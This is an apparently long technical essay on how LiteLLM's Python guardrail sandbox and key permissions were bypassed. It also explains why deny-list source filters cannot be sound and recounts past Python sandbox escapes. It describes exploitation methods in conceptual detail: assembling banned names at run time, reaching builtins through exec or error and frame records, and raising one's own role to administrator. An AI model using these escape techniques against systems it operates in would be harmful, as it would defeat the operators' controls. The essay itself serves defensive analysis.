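# how a pure restriction would combine them
allowed = role_permits and (list_is_empty or in_list)
```

When `in_list` is true, LiteLLM's version is true for any role. This mattered mainly because ordinary users, not just administrators, could write the list. They could create their own keys, and the gateway checked only that a new key belonged to the requester, not what the list contained. A user could therefore create a key that worked on every endpoint. On 9 April, BerriAI stopped non-administrators from setting the list, but several other functions for creating and changing keys still accepted it unchecked. BerriAI closed the last of these gaps on 24 April.

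CVE-2026-47102 was a missing check in the `/user/update` endpoint. The endpoint checked that users were updating their own records, but it did not check which fields they changed, so anyone who could reach it could set their own `user_role` to `proxy_admin`. An `org_admin` could reach it by design, and an `internal_user` could reach it with a key made through CVE-2026-47101.

A central check could not have solved this alone. It can detect a call to `/user/update`, which may be legitimate, but it does not examine whether the request changes an email address or a role. Only the endpoint has that information. According to Obsidian Security, the central check relied on the key's list and the endpoints relied on the central check, as if each earlier layer had already done the checking.

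Before version 1.82.0, the guardrail endpoints relied on the central check, so an ordinary user with an all-purpose key could submit guardrail code directly. Version 1.82.0 added a second check, of the user's role, which blocked this direct route about two months before BerriAI finished repairing the key lists. The role check did not stop an attacker who first used CVE-2026-47102 to change their own role to administrator.

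### Other settings that could run code

Two more LiteLLM functions ran what callers submitted, and neither checked the caller's role. CVE-2026-42271 was in the preview function for MCP tool servers. Attackers used that function on Wiz's honeypots to submit a command that installed a cryptocurrency miner. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, any valid key was enough to make the gateway run such a command, even one that an administrator had issued to an ordinary user for calling models.

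Exploiting the flaw on its own required a key, as LiteLLM emphasised. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai then found that attackers could get past the key check through a separate flaw in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM uses to handle requests. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists CVE-2026-42271 as exploited and gave federal civilian agencies until 22 June to deal with it. Help Net Security had no details of the attacks and could not confirm that they also used the Starlette flaw.

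CVE-2026-35029 affected `/config/update`, which changes the gateway's settings while it is running. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's account of its April repairs, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) acknowledged that the endpoint had not checked the caller's role. Some of LiteLLM's settings name Python code for the gateway to load. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), a caller could point such a setting at their own code, or replace the user name and password of a more privileged account. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that the security company Check Point had described a version of the attack in which the gateway loaded a malicious Python module from cloud storage. Zenity Labs reports in *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* that its decoys have also recorded attempts to exploit this flaw.

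According to LiteLLM, version 1.83.0 fixed CVE-2026-35029, but Check Point recommends 1.83.9. Check Point reported a second flaw at the same time, so it may have chosen a version that fixed both.

| LiteLLM function | What the caller submits | Who could use it before the repair | Who can use it now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrail endpoints | Python code | Administrators, and users with an unchecked key list | Administrators |
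| MCP preview (CVE-2026-42271) | A command that starts a tool server | Anyone with a valid key | Administrators |
| Configuration update (CVE-2026-35029) | Settings, some of which name code to load | Anyone with a valid key | Administrators |

The repair to the MCP preview limited the function to administrators, but the gateway still runs the commands they submit. Whether a request is an attack or a normal use of the feature therefore depends on who sends it, because its effect on the server is the same either way. Letting administrators run commands is reasonable for a function that has to start programs, but it makes a compromised administrator account more dangerous. Guardrails rarely need control of the server to check text, so LiteLLM can restrict their code as well as who may submit it.

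### Three scores for one flaw

The disagreement over administrators also affects severity scores. Vulnerability databases use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. BerriAI's advisory rates CVE-2026-59821, the flaw in the live guardrail endpoints, at 2.1, while GitLab rates it at 4.7 and Red Hat at 7.2. INCIBE shows both 2.1 (low) and 7.2 (high) on the same page.

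The scores differ partly because BerriAI used CVSS 4.0, which calculates them differently from version 3.1, which GitLab and Red Hat used. But GitLab and Red Hat also disagree with each other. Both assume that the attacker needs high privileges, meaning an administrator's, and their assessments differ only on the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, each of which GitLab rated low and Red Hat rated high.

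For a flaw of this kind, a CVSS 3.1 score is the sum of a number for impact and a number for how easy the attack is, rounded up to one decimal place. High impact contributes 5.873 and low impact 3.373. The need for an administrator's privileges reduces the number for ease to 1.235. The sums are 7.108 and 4.608, which round up to Red Hat's 7.2 and GitLab's 4.7. Changing only the privileges produces the other scores in this table:

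| Privileges the attacker needs | Low impact | High impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator | 4.7 (GitLab) | 7.2 (Red Hat) |
| Ordinary user | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| None | 7.3 | 9.8 |

Red Hat's rating is easier to defend. According to BerriAI's own advisory, as reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), an attacker could run any code in the gateway's container and expose its secrets, which is hard to call a low impact. The score is already lower because the attacker must be an administrator, so lowering the impact too, on the grounds that administrators already have most of these powers, would count their trusted status twice.

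The scores for CVE-2026-40217 make the low rating look even stranger. That flaw gives an attacker the same control over the same process, and OSV lists it with a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.5, calculated for high impact and an attacker with administrator privileges. OSV also lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8, calculated for an ordinary user. The higher score fits versions before 1.82.0, where CVE-2026-47101 let ordinary users reach the test endpoint, though it seems to contradict the advisory's statement that the endpoint requires an administrator's credential by default.

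A published score has to be based on one kind of attacker for every installation. On a gateway that has no master key or still accepts `sk-1234`, anyone who can connect may be able to act as an administrator, so 9.8 is the more realistic score.

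## Why a filter on source text misses words built at run time

LiteLLM's original filter searched the text of a guardrail for forbidden words, and X41 D-Sec got past it partly by assembling those words while the code ran. Adding more patterns to the filter would not solve the problem, because a program can use words that appear nowhere in its text.

### A filter for one word

Suppose a company lets its staff write small Python programs that read personnel records. Each record is a dictionary, such as `{"name": "Ana", "salary": 52000}`. The company wants to keep pay private, so it bans the word "salary" from the programs:

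```python
def text_filter(source):
    return "reject" if "salary" in source else "accept"
```

A text deny-list like this one accepts or rejects a program based only on its source text. It is sound if no program it accepts uses a forbidden name, whatever input the program receives. Here, using the name means looking up the key "salary" in a record.

| Submitted code | Filter's answer | Does it look up the salary? |
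| --- | --- | --- |
| `record["name"]` | Accept | No |
| `record["salary"]` | Reject | Yes |
| `record["name"]  # ignores salary` | Reject | No |
| `record["sal" + "ary"]` | Accept | Yes |

In the third row, a comment triggers the filter although the program does nothing wrong, which is annoying but safe. The fourth row shows that the filter is unsound, meaning it can pass a program it should block.

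The filter looks for the six letters of "salary" in a row, but in the fourth program a quotation mark, a space and a plus sign come between "sal" and "ary". When the program runs, Python evaluates the expression inside the square brackets, which produces the string "salary". Python then compares that string with the keys in the dictionary, letter by letter. The lookup doesn't depend on how the program built the string, so it succeeds and returns 52000.

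### Thirty-one ways to split a six-letter word

A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring letters. A programmer can cut the word or leave it joined at each gap, so there are 2^(n−1) ways to divide it into consecutive pieces. For "salary", that is 2^5, or 32. One of these leaves the word whole, and the other 31 pass the filter. A twelve-letter word has 2,047 divisions that pass the filter.

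Banning the pieces as well would cause many more false alarms, because "sal" also occurs in "sales" and "universal", and "ary" in "library" and "summary". It still would not work, because one of the 31 divisions cuts "salary" into six single letters, and to block that one the filter has to ban at least one of those letters. The required function name `apply_guardrail` contains all of them except s, and few useful programs avoid s.

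Even 31 is an undercount, because it includes only pieces of the word itself, in their original order. All of these expressions also produce "salary":

```python
"yralas"[::-1]          # reversed
"SALARY".lower()        # changed to lower case
"salami"[:4] + "ry"     # the first four letters of another word
```

There is no limit to the number of expressions that can build a blocked word at run time, and an attacker needs only one that the filter misses.

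### Names that arrive with the request

A program does not even have to contain the pieces. This one takes the name from a message:

```python
def read_field(record, message):
    return record[message]
```

It returns "Ana" for the message "name" and 52000 for the message "salary". The source text is the same both times, so inspecting it cannot show which name will arrive.

Guardrails work this way because they process messages that nobody has written yet, and an attacker can put anything in a message. One hostile guardrail that Zenity Labs captured took the command to run from the text of the test message, so the attacker could have reused the same source code for any command.

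An analyst who read `read_field` carefully would notice that it can look up any name. A sound filter would therefore have to reject it, even if every message the company received asked only for names and job titles.

Researchers met the same problem in web browsers. In the late 2000s, Facebook let outside developers add small JavaScript applications to users' profile pages, and it had to keep those applications away from the rest of the page. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly (2009), in *Run-Time Enforcement of Secure JavaScript Subsets*, studied how to do this. If someone could work out from a program's text which property names it would access (properties are JavaScript's named parts of objects), a simple check against a list would be enough. They concluded that the problem is intractable for JavaScript in general, because programs can compute property names with string operations. Their example,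 with spacing added, is:

```javascript
o = {prop: 42}; m = "pr"; n = "op"; o[m + n]
```

This returns 42, although the lookup never contains the whole word "prop". The program contains that word only where it creates the object. In an attack, the object would already be on the page, and the attacker's code would contain only the pieces.

Maffeis and colleagues also point out that a program can use a name without writing or building it. When JavaScript adds an object to text, it first converts it to text by calling the object's `toString` property, even if the program never mentions that name. Similarly, `len(x)` in Python runs the `__len__` method on many kinds of object, so a filter that bans `__len__` would not stop a program from running the method.

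In JavaScript, the names that code can reach in this indirect way form a known list, apart from the numbers that index arrays. Computed names are the main obstacle. To make the set of names predictable, the researchers had to remove both `eval` and square-bracket lookup, which is the normal way to read an item from an array.

### No exact filter can exist

A better filter might analyse what a program does with its strings instead of searching the source text for banned words. Ideally, the filter would be exact, meaning that it would accept every program that never looks up the salary and reject every program that sometimes does.

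No exact filter exists. The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that someone has written an exact filter, which always finishes and always gives the right answer.
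2. Take any program M and any input x, and write a new program that first simulates M on x and then looks up the salary:

```python
def p(record):
    simulate(M, x)                  # continues until M stops
    return record["sal" + "ary"]
```

3. The simulation has no access to the record, so only the last line can look up the salary. If M stops on x, Python reaches that line. If M runs forever, Python never gets there.
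4. The exact filter therefore accepts `p` if M runs forever and rejects it if M stops. By running the filter on `p`, anyone could solve the halting problem for M and x, which is impossible.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) states that ensuring in advance that a program will never perform a prohibited action is equivalent to solving the halting problem, whether the action is reading a salary or writing to a disk's boot sector.

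Soundness alone is easy, since a filter that rejects every program is sound. But a sound filter cannot also be exact, so it must reject some harmless programs, and in fact infinitely many. If it rejected only finitely many, the company could list them as exceptions and make the filter exact.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example of a short program that is hard to judge. Adapted to the salary records, it would be:

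```python
def p(record):
    n = 4
    while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
        n = n + 2
    return record["sal" + "ary"]
```

The program goes through the even numbers greater than 2 until it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the program never reads a salary, and an exact filter would have to accept it. Nobody could justify accepting it without proving the conjecture.

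Salaries and forbidden names are only one case of this. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) paraphrases Henry Rice's 1953 theorem: all interesting questions about a program's behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers them correctly for every program. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) illustrates this with a single C program that takes an equation and searches for a whole-number solution. No analyser can tell for every equation whether that program will stop. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) notes a similar result by Fred Cohen, that no algorithm can detect all malware.

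According to *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker*, an analysis tool will either report errors that do not exist or miss some that do. Developers can live with some mistakes, so a tool that misses one bug in ten is still worth running. The same miss rate makes a sandbox much less useful, because an attacker can keep trying programs until one gets through.

The proof covers every automatic method that has to answer before the program runs, including a language model's review of the code. A model may well catch `"sal" + "ary"`, but Pérez-Acle counts trained classifiers among the checkers that must make a mistake or decline to answer on some program.

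A tool that could join two constant strings would have found many of the split words that LiteLLM's filter missed, without solving the halting problem. The proof matters because it limits what better filters can achieve, though it concerns the worst case. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs in a toy language, and 1.6% of them performed a forbidden operation. Test runs of 128 steps caught all of these. An attacker can deliberately write a program that delays the forbidden operation, which random programs rarely do.

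### What a time limit changes

The halting problem concerns programs that may run forever, but LiteLLM stops a guardrail at its time limit, normally 30 seconds. You can therefore find out whether a guardrail will look up the salary on a known input by running it until the limit and watching what it does.

Hamlen and colleagues observe that a program can read at most 100 characters in 100 steps, so a checker could in principle try every possible input of that length. The question is therefore decidable, but there are far too many inputs to try in practice. A message of 100 lower-case letters, without spaces or punctuation, can take 26^100 forms, a number with 142 digits.

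A cleverer checker might reach the answer by reasoning about the code, without running it. Sometimes this works, but not always, as this program shows:

```python
def contrary(record):
    if checker(own_source, time_limit) == "accept":
        return record["sal" + "ary"]
    return None
```

The program runs the checker on its own source and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker accepts the program, the program looks up the salary. If the checker rejects it, the program does nothing, so the rejection was a mistake. The checker can avoid being wrong only by running so long that the program hits the time limit before the checker finishes. Pérez-Acle uses this to prove that a checker that is always right must, on some programs, take as long as the time limit, up to a constant factor.

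Pérez-Acle also tested this with eight checkers and time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, writing a contrary program for each. At every limit, the checker that ran the program for the full time was right and the other seven were wrong, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation.

LiteLLM's limit is 30 seconds. The number of steps that fit into that time depends on the server's speed and load, so a checker would have to allow for the fastest case.

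If running a program is the reliable way to learn what it does, the gateway may as well check the program during the real run, when it has the real message. Such an enforcement mechanism stops the program just before it does something forbidden, so it doesn't need to predict the program's behavior. It also allows `read_field` as long as the messages name permitted fields.

LiteLLM already enforces its time limit while a guardrail runs. According to LiteLLM, the gateway checks the time at every pass through a loop and ends the run when the time is up. It doesn't try to predict which guardrails will run too long, which would be a version of the halting problem. Facebook similarly checked names at run time, by inspecting the finished string just before each square-bracket lookup, so how the program had built the string didn't matter.

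Hamlen and colleagues mention that checking at run time usually slows the program down and may discover a violation only after the program has done part of its work. For example, a guardrail may already have sent a request to another service when the gateway stops it. The check also protects only the operations it covers, so one uncovered way of looking up a name is enough to defeat it.

### Improving the filter

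LiteLLM's developers could have kept the text filter and strengthened it in several ways, each of which catches some attacks.

The quickest fix is to add patterns. *CWE-184*, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", is the entry for filters of this type in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. One of its examples is a filter that removes the word "script" from web pages but misses it in capital letters. Another blocks web addresses beginning with "http" and "https" but not "ftp". A new pattern fixes each of these. For split words, the company could add a pattern that matches two quoted strings with a plus sign between them. This would catch `"sal" + "ary"`, but it would also catch many harmless programs that put a sentence together, and it would miss the reversed word and the message.

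A filter can catch another group of tricks by decoding the text before searching it. In Python, `"\x73alary"` is another way to write "salary", because `\x73` is the code for the letter s. The filter can translate such codes, as well as any common encodings it supports. But an author can also invent an encoding. If the program contains "tbmbsz" and a loop that moves each letter back by one place in the alphabet, the result is "salary", and the filter can detect that only by running the loop.

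Filters that change the text can create what they are meant to block. If a filter deletes the word "salary" from "salsalaryary", the remaining letters spell "salary". MITRE describes a script that encodes dangerous characters in a user name before using the name in an operating-system command. The script replaces an apostrophe with a code ending in a semicolon, which the operating system treats as a separator between commands. An attacker who could not type a semicolon could therefore produce one by typing an apostrophe.

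Joining constant strings is more systematic. The standard Python compiler already turns `"sal" + "ary"` into `"salary"` to save time, so a filter could search the program after this step. A more thorough analyser could also follow constants through variables:

```python
first = "sal"
second = "ary"
record[first + second]              # the analyser can work this out

record[first + message[:3]]         # the analyser cannot
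```

The last line looks up the salary if the message begins with "ary". When the analyser cannot work out a string, a filter that accepts the program is unsound, but one that rejects it will also block harmless programs, such as those that look up whichever permitted fields a form lists. More sophisticated analysis reduces the number of unknown strings but, by the halting argument, cannot eliminate them all.

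Pérez-Acle tested a simple sound rule on complete collections of very small abstract machines. The rule accepted a machine only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it, even in parts that never ran. It accepted 71.9% of the harmless machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. These percentages do not carry over to Python programs, and the toy model had no way to assemble an operation from pieces. They do show how quickly the share of harmless programs rejected by a simple sound rule can rise as programs grow.

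Banning string operations to prevent fragmentation would remove one of the main reasons for having guardrails, since a guardrail that replaces a social security number with "[SSN]" has to build a new string. The ban would also have to cover many operations, because addition, slicing, reversing, replacing and changing case can all produce new words. It would include several of LiteLLM's own helpers. For example, `lower("SALARY")` and `regex_replace("sal-ary", "-", "")` both return the forbidden word "salary".

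It makes more sense to let programs build any string and restrict where they can use one as a name. A guardrail needs to look up keys in the message data, but it doesn't need to look up the internals of Python objects by name. The restriction has to cover every way a string can become a name. X41's bytecode trick used one that LiteLLM's filter did not cover.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

Under fail-safe defaults, an old principle of computer security, a system refuses everything except what a rule explicitly permits. One argument for this is that users notice when the rules are incomplete. If an allow-list leaves out something harmless, such as a function for counting words, a user who needs that function will soon complain. Ordinary use won't reveal a dangerous gap in a deny-list, because honest users have no reason to write `"sal" + "ary"`, so the first person to find the gap may be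 an attacker.

An allow-list also blocks any function added in a new version of Python until someone approves it, whereas a deny-list lets the function through unless someone adds it to the list.

An allow-list does not help if it still filters words in the source text. If the list permits "sal", "ary" and the plus sign, code can join them into "salary" at run time. The allow-list has to restrict what the program can do when it runs, or permit only forms of code that cannot turn a computed string into a dangerous name.

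According to MITRE, developers often use lists of bad inputs as a quick fix instead of fixing the underlying cause, and such lists tend to cover only the best-known attacks. MITRE has had an entry for this weakness since 2006, and *CWE-184*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), links 372 vulnerabilities to it. That number depends on how analysts label their reports and doesn't show what share of deny-lists fail, but the mistake is still common.

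Two of the recent cases involve AI tools. In August 2026, CIRCL listed a flaw in the command-line version of Continue, a coding assistant. When the assistant ran unattended, its only protection against destructive commands was an incomplete deny-list. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, from another vulnerability database, includes a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building LLM applications. Flowise ran model-written Python scripts without a proper sandbox, so an attacker who could send messages to the application might get the model to write a malicious script. In both products, the computer's operator may not have read the code or command before it ran, which leaves even less protection when a filter fails.

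### Deny-lists as alarms

MITRE advises against relying only on a list of bad inputs, and recommends using one just to detect suspicious activity. This suits guardrails well because an honest author has little reason to name Python's internals in a program that checks messages, so a match deserves attention. False alarms also do less harm if they lead an administrator to review the code than if they make the gateway refuse to run it.

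A deny-list also catches careless attempts, such as guardrails with plain import statements. It can help honest users too. Someone who writes `import json` out of habit gets an immediate error and can switch to LiteLLM's own `json_parse`.

An alarm that depends on particular words misses the same attacks as a filter. Zenity Labs recommends watching for guardrails that assemble the names of Python internals from fragments. If an operator searches for the exact fragments in the captured code, an attacker can split the names differently. Searching for any long series of very short strings would be harder to evade but would cause more false alarms.

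Zenity also suggests monitoring requests, which an attacker has to send however the guardrail's code is worded. It recommends that operators raise an alarm when a request from the internet reaches the guardrail test endpoint, which only administrators have reason to use, or when someone tries one master key after another.

A lack of alarms is weak evidence that no one has attacked the gateway. LiteLLM is open source, so attackers can test variations of their code on their own copy until one passes the filter, then send only that one to the real server.

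## Why removing dangerous names leaves dangerous objects in reach

A name in Python is a label for an object. Deleting the label does not delete the object if the program can still reach it another way:

```python
diary = ["Monday: dentist"]
notes = diary          # a second name for the same list
del diary
notes[0]               # "Monday: dentist"
```

After the third line, using `diary` causes an error, but the list is intact. The same thing happens when a sandbox removes `open` from a guardrail's dictionary of names. The gateway still needs the function that opens files, so the function stays in memory and other objects still refer to it. Even a filter that caught every forbidden word, however the code assembled it, could still fail, because permitted words might lead to the same function.

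### A map of what the code can reach

You can draw a running program as a directed graph in which each point is an object, such as a string, a function or a module. An arrow leads from one object to another if code that has the first can get the second from it, for instance by reading an item in a dictionary. A sandbox gives the submitted code a few objects to start with, and the code is confined only if no path leads from those objects to a dangerous one. This has to stay true as the program runs, since a function call can return an object the code did not have before.

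Suppose a gateway supplies guardrails with two functions. One, `shorten`, trims long messages. The other, `opener`, opens any file, and the administrator now regrets including it. `shorten` comes from a module of text tools, which also uses `opener` to load a list of abbreviations. This program records the arrows and follows them:

```python
refers_to = {
    "supplied names": ["shorten", "opener"],
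    "shorten": ["text tools"],
    "text tools": ["shorten", "opener"],
    "opener": [],
}

def reachable(start):
    found, waiting = {start}, [start]
    while waiting:
        for target in refers_to[waiting.pop()]:
            if target not in found:
                found.add(target)
                waiting.append(target)
    return found

refers_to["supplied names"].remove("opener")    # delete the name
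"opener" in reachable("supplied names")         # True
```

Deleting the name removed the direct path but left the one through `shorten` and its module. If no two of k paths share an arrow, blocking them all takes at least k removals, and the sandbox's author first has to know the paths exist.

*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, uses this kind of argument to put limits on what a program can do. If two parts of the graph are not connected, nothing in either part can connect them. The argument's great advantage over a text filter is that it does not depend on how the code is worded. When no path leads to `opener`, a guardrail can build any string and still not open a file. The analysis may be too cautious, because a path can exist that a particular program never takes. Miller and Shapiro accept this because it is useful to know reliably that a program cannot reach an object, even if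 the analysis can otherwise show only that it might.

In the example, the administrator can't simply remove the remaining references. `shorten` uses its module to find the other functions it calls, and the module needs `opener`. The gateway's own code should be able to follow these references and the guardrail's code should not, but Python barely distinguishes between the two.

### Why Python's objects are so closely connected

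X41 D-Sec escaped from LiteLLM's sandbox through the link that every ordinary Python function keeps to its module. *CPyGraph* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing compiled Python, lists other links. A function defined inside another keeps a link to any of the outer function's variables that it uses, and a method taken from an object keeps links to both the object and the underlying function.

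Python also keeps a record of each function call in progress, with its variables and a link to the call that started it. It normally discards the record when the call ends, but some functions can pause and resume later, and these keep their records while paused. An error also keeps the records of the calls it passed through, so that Python can show the programmer where it happened. Code that obtains a paused function or an error may therefore be able to follow these links to the variables of the program that called it.

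These connections exist because they are useful for debugging and testing, but they also make programs hard to analyse. *A Library for Representing Python Programs as Graphs for Machine Learning* (2022) offers only a best-effort analysis, partly because Python code can inspect and change the records of running calls.

Helper functions are the most awkward case for a sandbox, because a useful helper often needs something that its user should not have:

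```python
def make_checker(password):
    def check(guess):
        return guess == password
    return check
```

The inner function returns only True or False, but it has to keep the password to make the comparison. In ordinary Python, anyone who has `check` can inspect it and read the password. Ivan Krstić demonstrated this with a similar function in a mailing-list discussion started by Python's creator, van Rossum (2009). A helper that connects to a database or opens files can expose that access in the same way, even if its results look harmless.

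### References as powers

In some programming languages, a helper can keep its references private, and programmers can use this to control access. This is called the object-capability model. In this model, a reference to an object gives code the power to use it, and there is no separate list of permissions.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate the idea with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file its user can open. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` needs no other access to the disk for this job, so a sandbox could remove the rest.

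They also separate permission from authority. Permission is the right to use an object directly, while authority covers everything a program can cause, including through other programs. If Alice can read a file and sends Bob copies of it, Bob has authority to read the file without permission to open it. A gateway's HTTP helper should likewise fetch web pages for the guardrail, within the helper's rules, without ever giving it the network connection. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) gives an example of the opposite case, in which an object holds a reference to another object but has no method that changes it. The first object then has permission without the authority to make changes.

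The model works only if programs cannot forge references. *safeL4* (2026), an operating-system kernel design, therefore accepts only the safe subset of Rust in its isolated components. Unrestricted Rust can manipulate memory addresses directly, so a program could make up a reference nobody gave it.

According to a design document from the Python project, written around the time of version 2.5, Python meets only one of three requirements: code cannot forge references. It does not give objects private storage or prevent changeable data from being shared across the boundary. The document proposed writing protective wrappers in C, where Python code cannot look inside them. In an exchange with Ben Laurie, Ka-Ping Yee thought that banning introspection and removing the global collection of modules might be enough. Laurie replied that Yee had just described `rexec`, Python's old restricted mode.

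### Tav's challenge

`rexec` had already failed by then. In *Challenge*, a 2009 thread with van Rossum, Martin von Löwis recalled that people had repeatedly found security holes in it and that a redesign of Python's classes ended its use. Van Rossum remembered an attack that got the trusted code to call one of its own functions with arguments chosen by the sandboxed code.

In February 2009, a developer known as Tav proposed reviving the idea for Google's App Engine, a hosting service for web applications. Tav blamed the earlier failures on building sandboxes from classes and wanted to build one from functions, following the object-capability model. A six-line patch would hide the few attributes that Tav believed let code inspect functions and reach other objects. Benjamin Peterson, a Python developer, doubted that anyone could maintain the protection as the language changed.

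On 23 February, Tav posted `safelite.py`, a small demonstration that gave users a tool for reading files, and challenged them to find a way to write one. Victor Stinner succeeded the same day, and tav (2009), in *Challenge*, posted a repaired version. Another participant, Farshid, then noticed that the trusted code passed a real file object to one of Python's standard functions. As tav explained, Farshid replaced that function with a new one and received the file object from the trusted code, without having to find a path to it.

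Another attack on `safelite.py` used a custom string, and Greg Ewing drew a broader lesson from it. In an object-capability system, an object starts with no powers and the programmer adds the ones it should have, but Python's objects start with many. A sandbox's author has to consider both the objects the trusted code gives out and those it receives, since an attacker's object may not behave as expected.

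### Three years of repairs to pysandbox

Stinner had broken Tav's sandbox, but he thought the idea was worth pursuing. He released his own version, pysandbox 1.0, in June 2010. It used an allow-list for builtins and a deny-list for object attributes. A chat bot on a French Python channel ran code in it, and most of its users were people looking for a way out. His account of the project, Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, describes the main problems:

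| Time | Problem | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months after release | Code could change the dictionary of builtins | Block common ways of deleting dictionary entries |
| Just after that repair | Code could change the same dictionary by another method | Block that method |
| Seven months later | The time limit did not stop long-running functions written in C | Remove the time limit |
| Autumn 2013 | Code could read any file through an error message | Block `compile`, which translates source text into bytecode |
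| Autumn 2013 | Code could reach the host's variables through an error's call records | Block access to those records |

In 2012, Stinner wrote that any omission from pysandbox's deny-list would be a vulnerability, but said there were no known vulnerabilities. A security challenge targeting pysandbox the following year exposed the last two flaws in the table in less than a day.

In one of those flaws, an error kept records of the calls around it, and those records gave an attacker a path out of the sandbox. The other came from how Python reports syntax errors. Python prints the offending line, and it opens the source file itself to do so. An attacker could claim that faulty code came from another file, and Python would print a line of that file. The attacker did not need a reference to the function that opens files, because the part of Python written in C opened the file. A search through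 the objects visible to Python code would not have found this connection.

This persuaded Stinner that the design was wrong. He argued that the code responsible for security should be small enough to check carefully, but pysandbox depended on all the C code in CPython, the standard version of Python. Two of CPython's main source directories had more than 126,000 lines of C. That total exaggerates the danger, because most of those lines probably have nothing to do with files or other people's variables. But someone would have to read them to find the ones that do, and `compile` was not an obvious place to look.

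The repairs had also made pysandbox hard to use. Sandboxed code could not delete an entry from a dictionary, and the host could not pass its own objects in. Stinner concluded that it was impractical for anything more complicated than `1+(2*3)`, and that a secure sandbox had to enclose the whole Python process. Nick Coghlan (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, recalled that Stinner had begun the project to prove sceptics, including Coghlan, wrong. Its failure is therefore better evidence than another sceptic's warning, although one volunteer's failure does not prove that nobody could succeed.

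### Ribbens tries a smaller language

Some of those who replied to Stinner disagreed with starting from all of Python and blocking parts of it. Josiah Carlson recommended deciding what was safe and exposing only that, and Christian Heimes suggested a limited, well-defined subset. Earlier attempts at this included CapPython, an object-capability subset presented in *ANNOUNCE* (Seaborn, 2008). It treated attributes beginning with an underscore as private, along with some special cases.

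Jon Ribbens (2016) tested a similar idea in *Challenge*. His program checked submitted code before running it and rejected any that used a name or attribute beginning with an underscore, as most of Python's internals do. It also withheld several builtins and banned two other attributes. Ribbens invited Python's developers to break it. He would consider the approach a failure if someone found an escape that no small patch could fix, or so many escapes that patching became hopeless.

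Arthur Darcet found the first escape in about an hour, when he noticed that submitted code could get all the builtins by calling `exec` with an empty dictionary. LiteLLM later left the same gap in its live guardrails. Half an hour later, Marcin Kościelnicki used the records of a paused function to reach the host's builtins. The feature he used was new in Python 3.5, which Ribbens had never used, so the attack also supported Peterson's earlier worry about language changes. Ribbens patched both escapes.

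Ribbens then allowed code to import 23 modules, giving it copies so that it could not tamper with the originals. The modules' functions still ran outside the sandbox's restrictions. Stinner found one that copies metadata from one function to another and used it to copy out a forbidden attribute. Through that attribute he reached the host's builtins and wrote a file. The checker did not detect any forbidden access in his code. Ribbens called the attack clever, admitted that adding imports had probably been foolish, and cut the list of modules sharply.

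Ribbens pointed out that after the first two holes, nobody had broken the version without imports. Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, answered with the attack on the imported module, which didn't really address that claim. But the test had lasted only four days. Fijalkowski (2016), a PyPy developer, objected in *Challenge* that patching the holes a mailing list finds does not make a program secure against people who will spend far longer attacking it. When others asked for a formal proof, Ribbens replied that almost none of the software running the internet has one. That is true, but most of that software is not designed to run programs written by strangers.

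They also disagreed about how much code one would have to check. Stinner counted about 20,000 lines of C in Python's string type alone, and a single bad line could be enough to break the sandbox. D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, thought this was the wrong measure, because strings have 44 public methods and an auditor could check what each one returns. `isdigit`, for example, returns True or False, whatever happens inside it.

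D'Aprano's approach is sound for finding paths in the graph, provided the auditor also checks what each method along the way does, such as opening a file. It doesn't cover bugs that corrupt memory. A program that can overwrite memory may be able to create a reference that was never in the graph, so any argument from reachability assumes that the C code works correctly. During the exchange, Serhiy Storchaka posted a few lines of ordinary Python that crashed the interpreter. Some crashes, though not all, give an attacker control.

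A method can also leak something valuable without returning an object. Stinner showed that Python's text-formatting method could read an attribute that Ribbens's checker would have blocked. Ribbens answered that the method produced only text, not the object itself. That may be good enough for a calculator, but a gateway's secrets are themselves text, so a function that can print the wrong attribute may reveal an API key.

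Ribbens wanted to know whether any useful part of Python could be made safe, even if only as a powerful calculator. Stinner proposed writing the calculator from scratch, with its own parser and limits. Ribbens's version would have accepted `2**(2**100)`, a number with about 1.3 × 10^30 binary digits, and run out of memory trying to compute it. Ribbens thought a separate calculator would gain little once it allowed function calls. He never recommended his program for real use, and its documentation warned against using it for anything.

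### PyPy's two processes

Fijalkowski recommended a different design, the sandbox in PyPy, an alternative version of Python. It puts no restrictions on the language. Submitted code runs in a separate process, using a build of PyPy that cannot open files or network connections itself. Whenever this build would normally make a request to the operating system, it sends a message to a controller process instead and waits for the reply.

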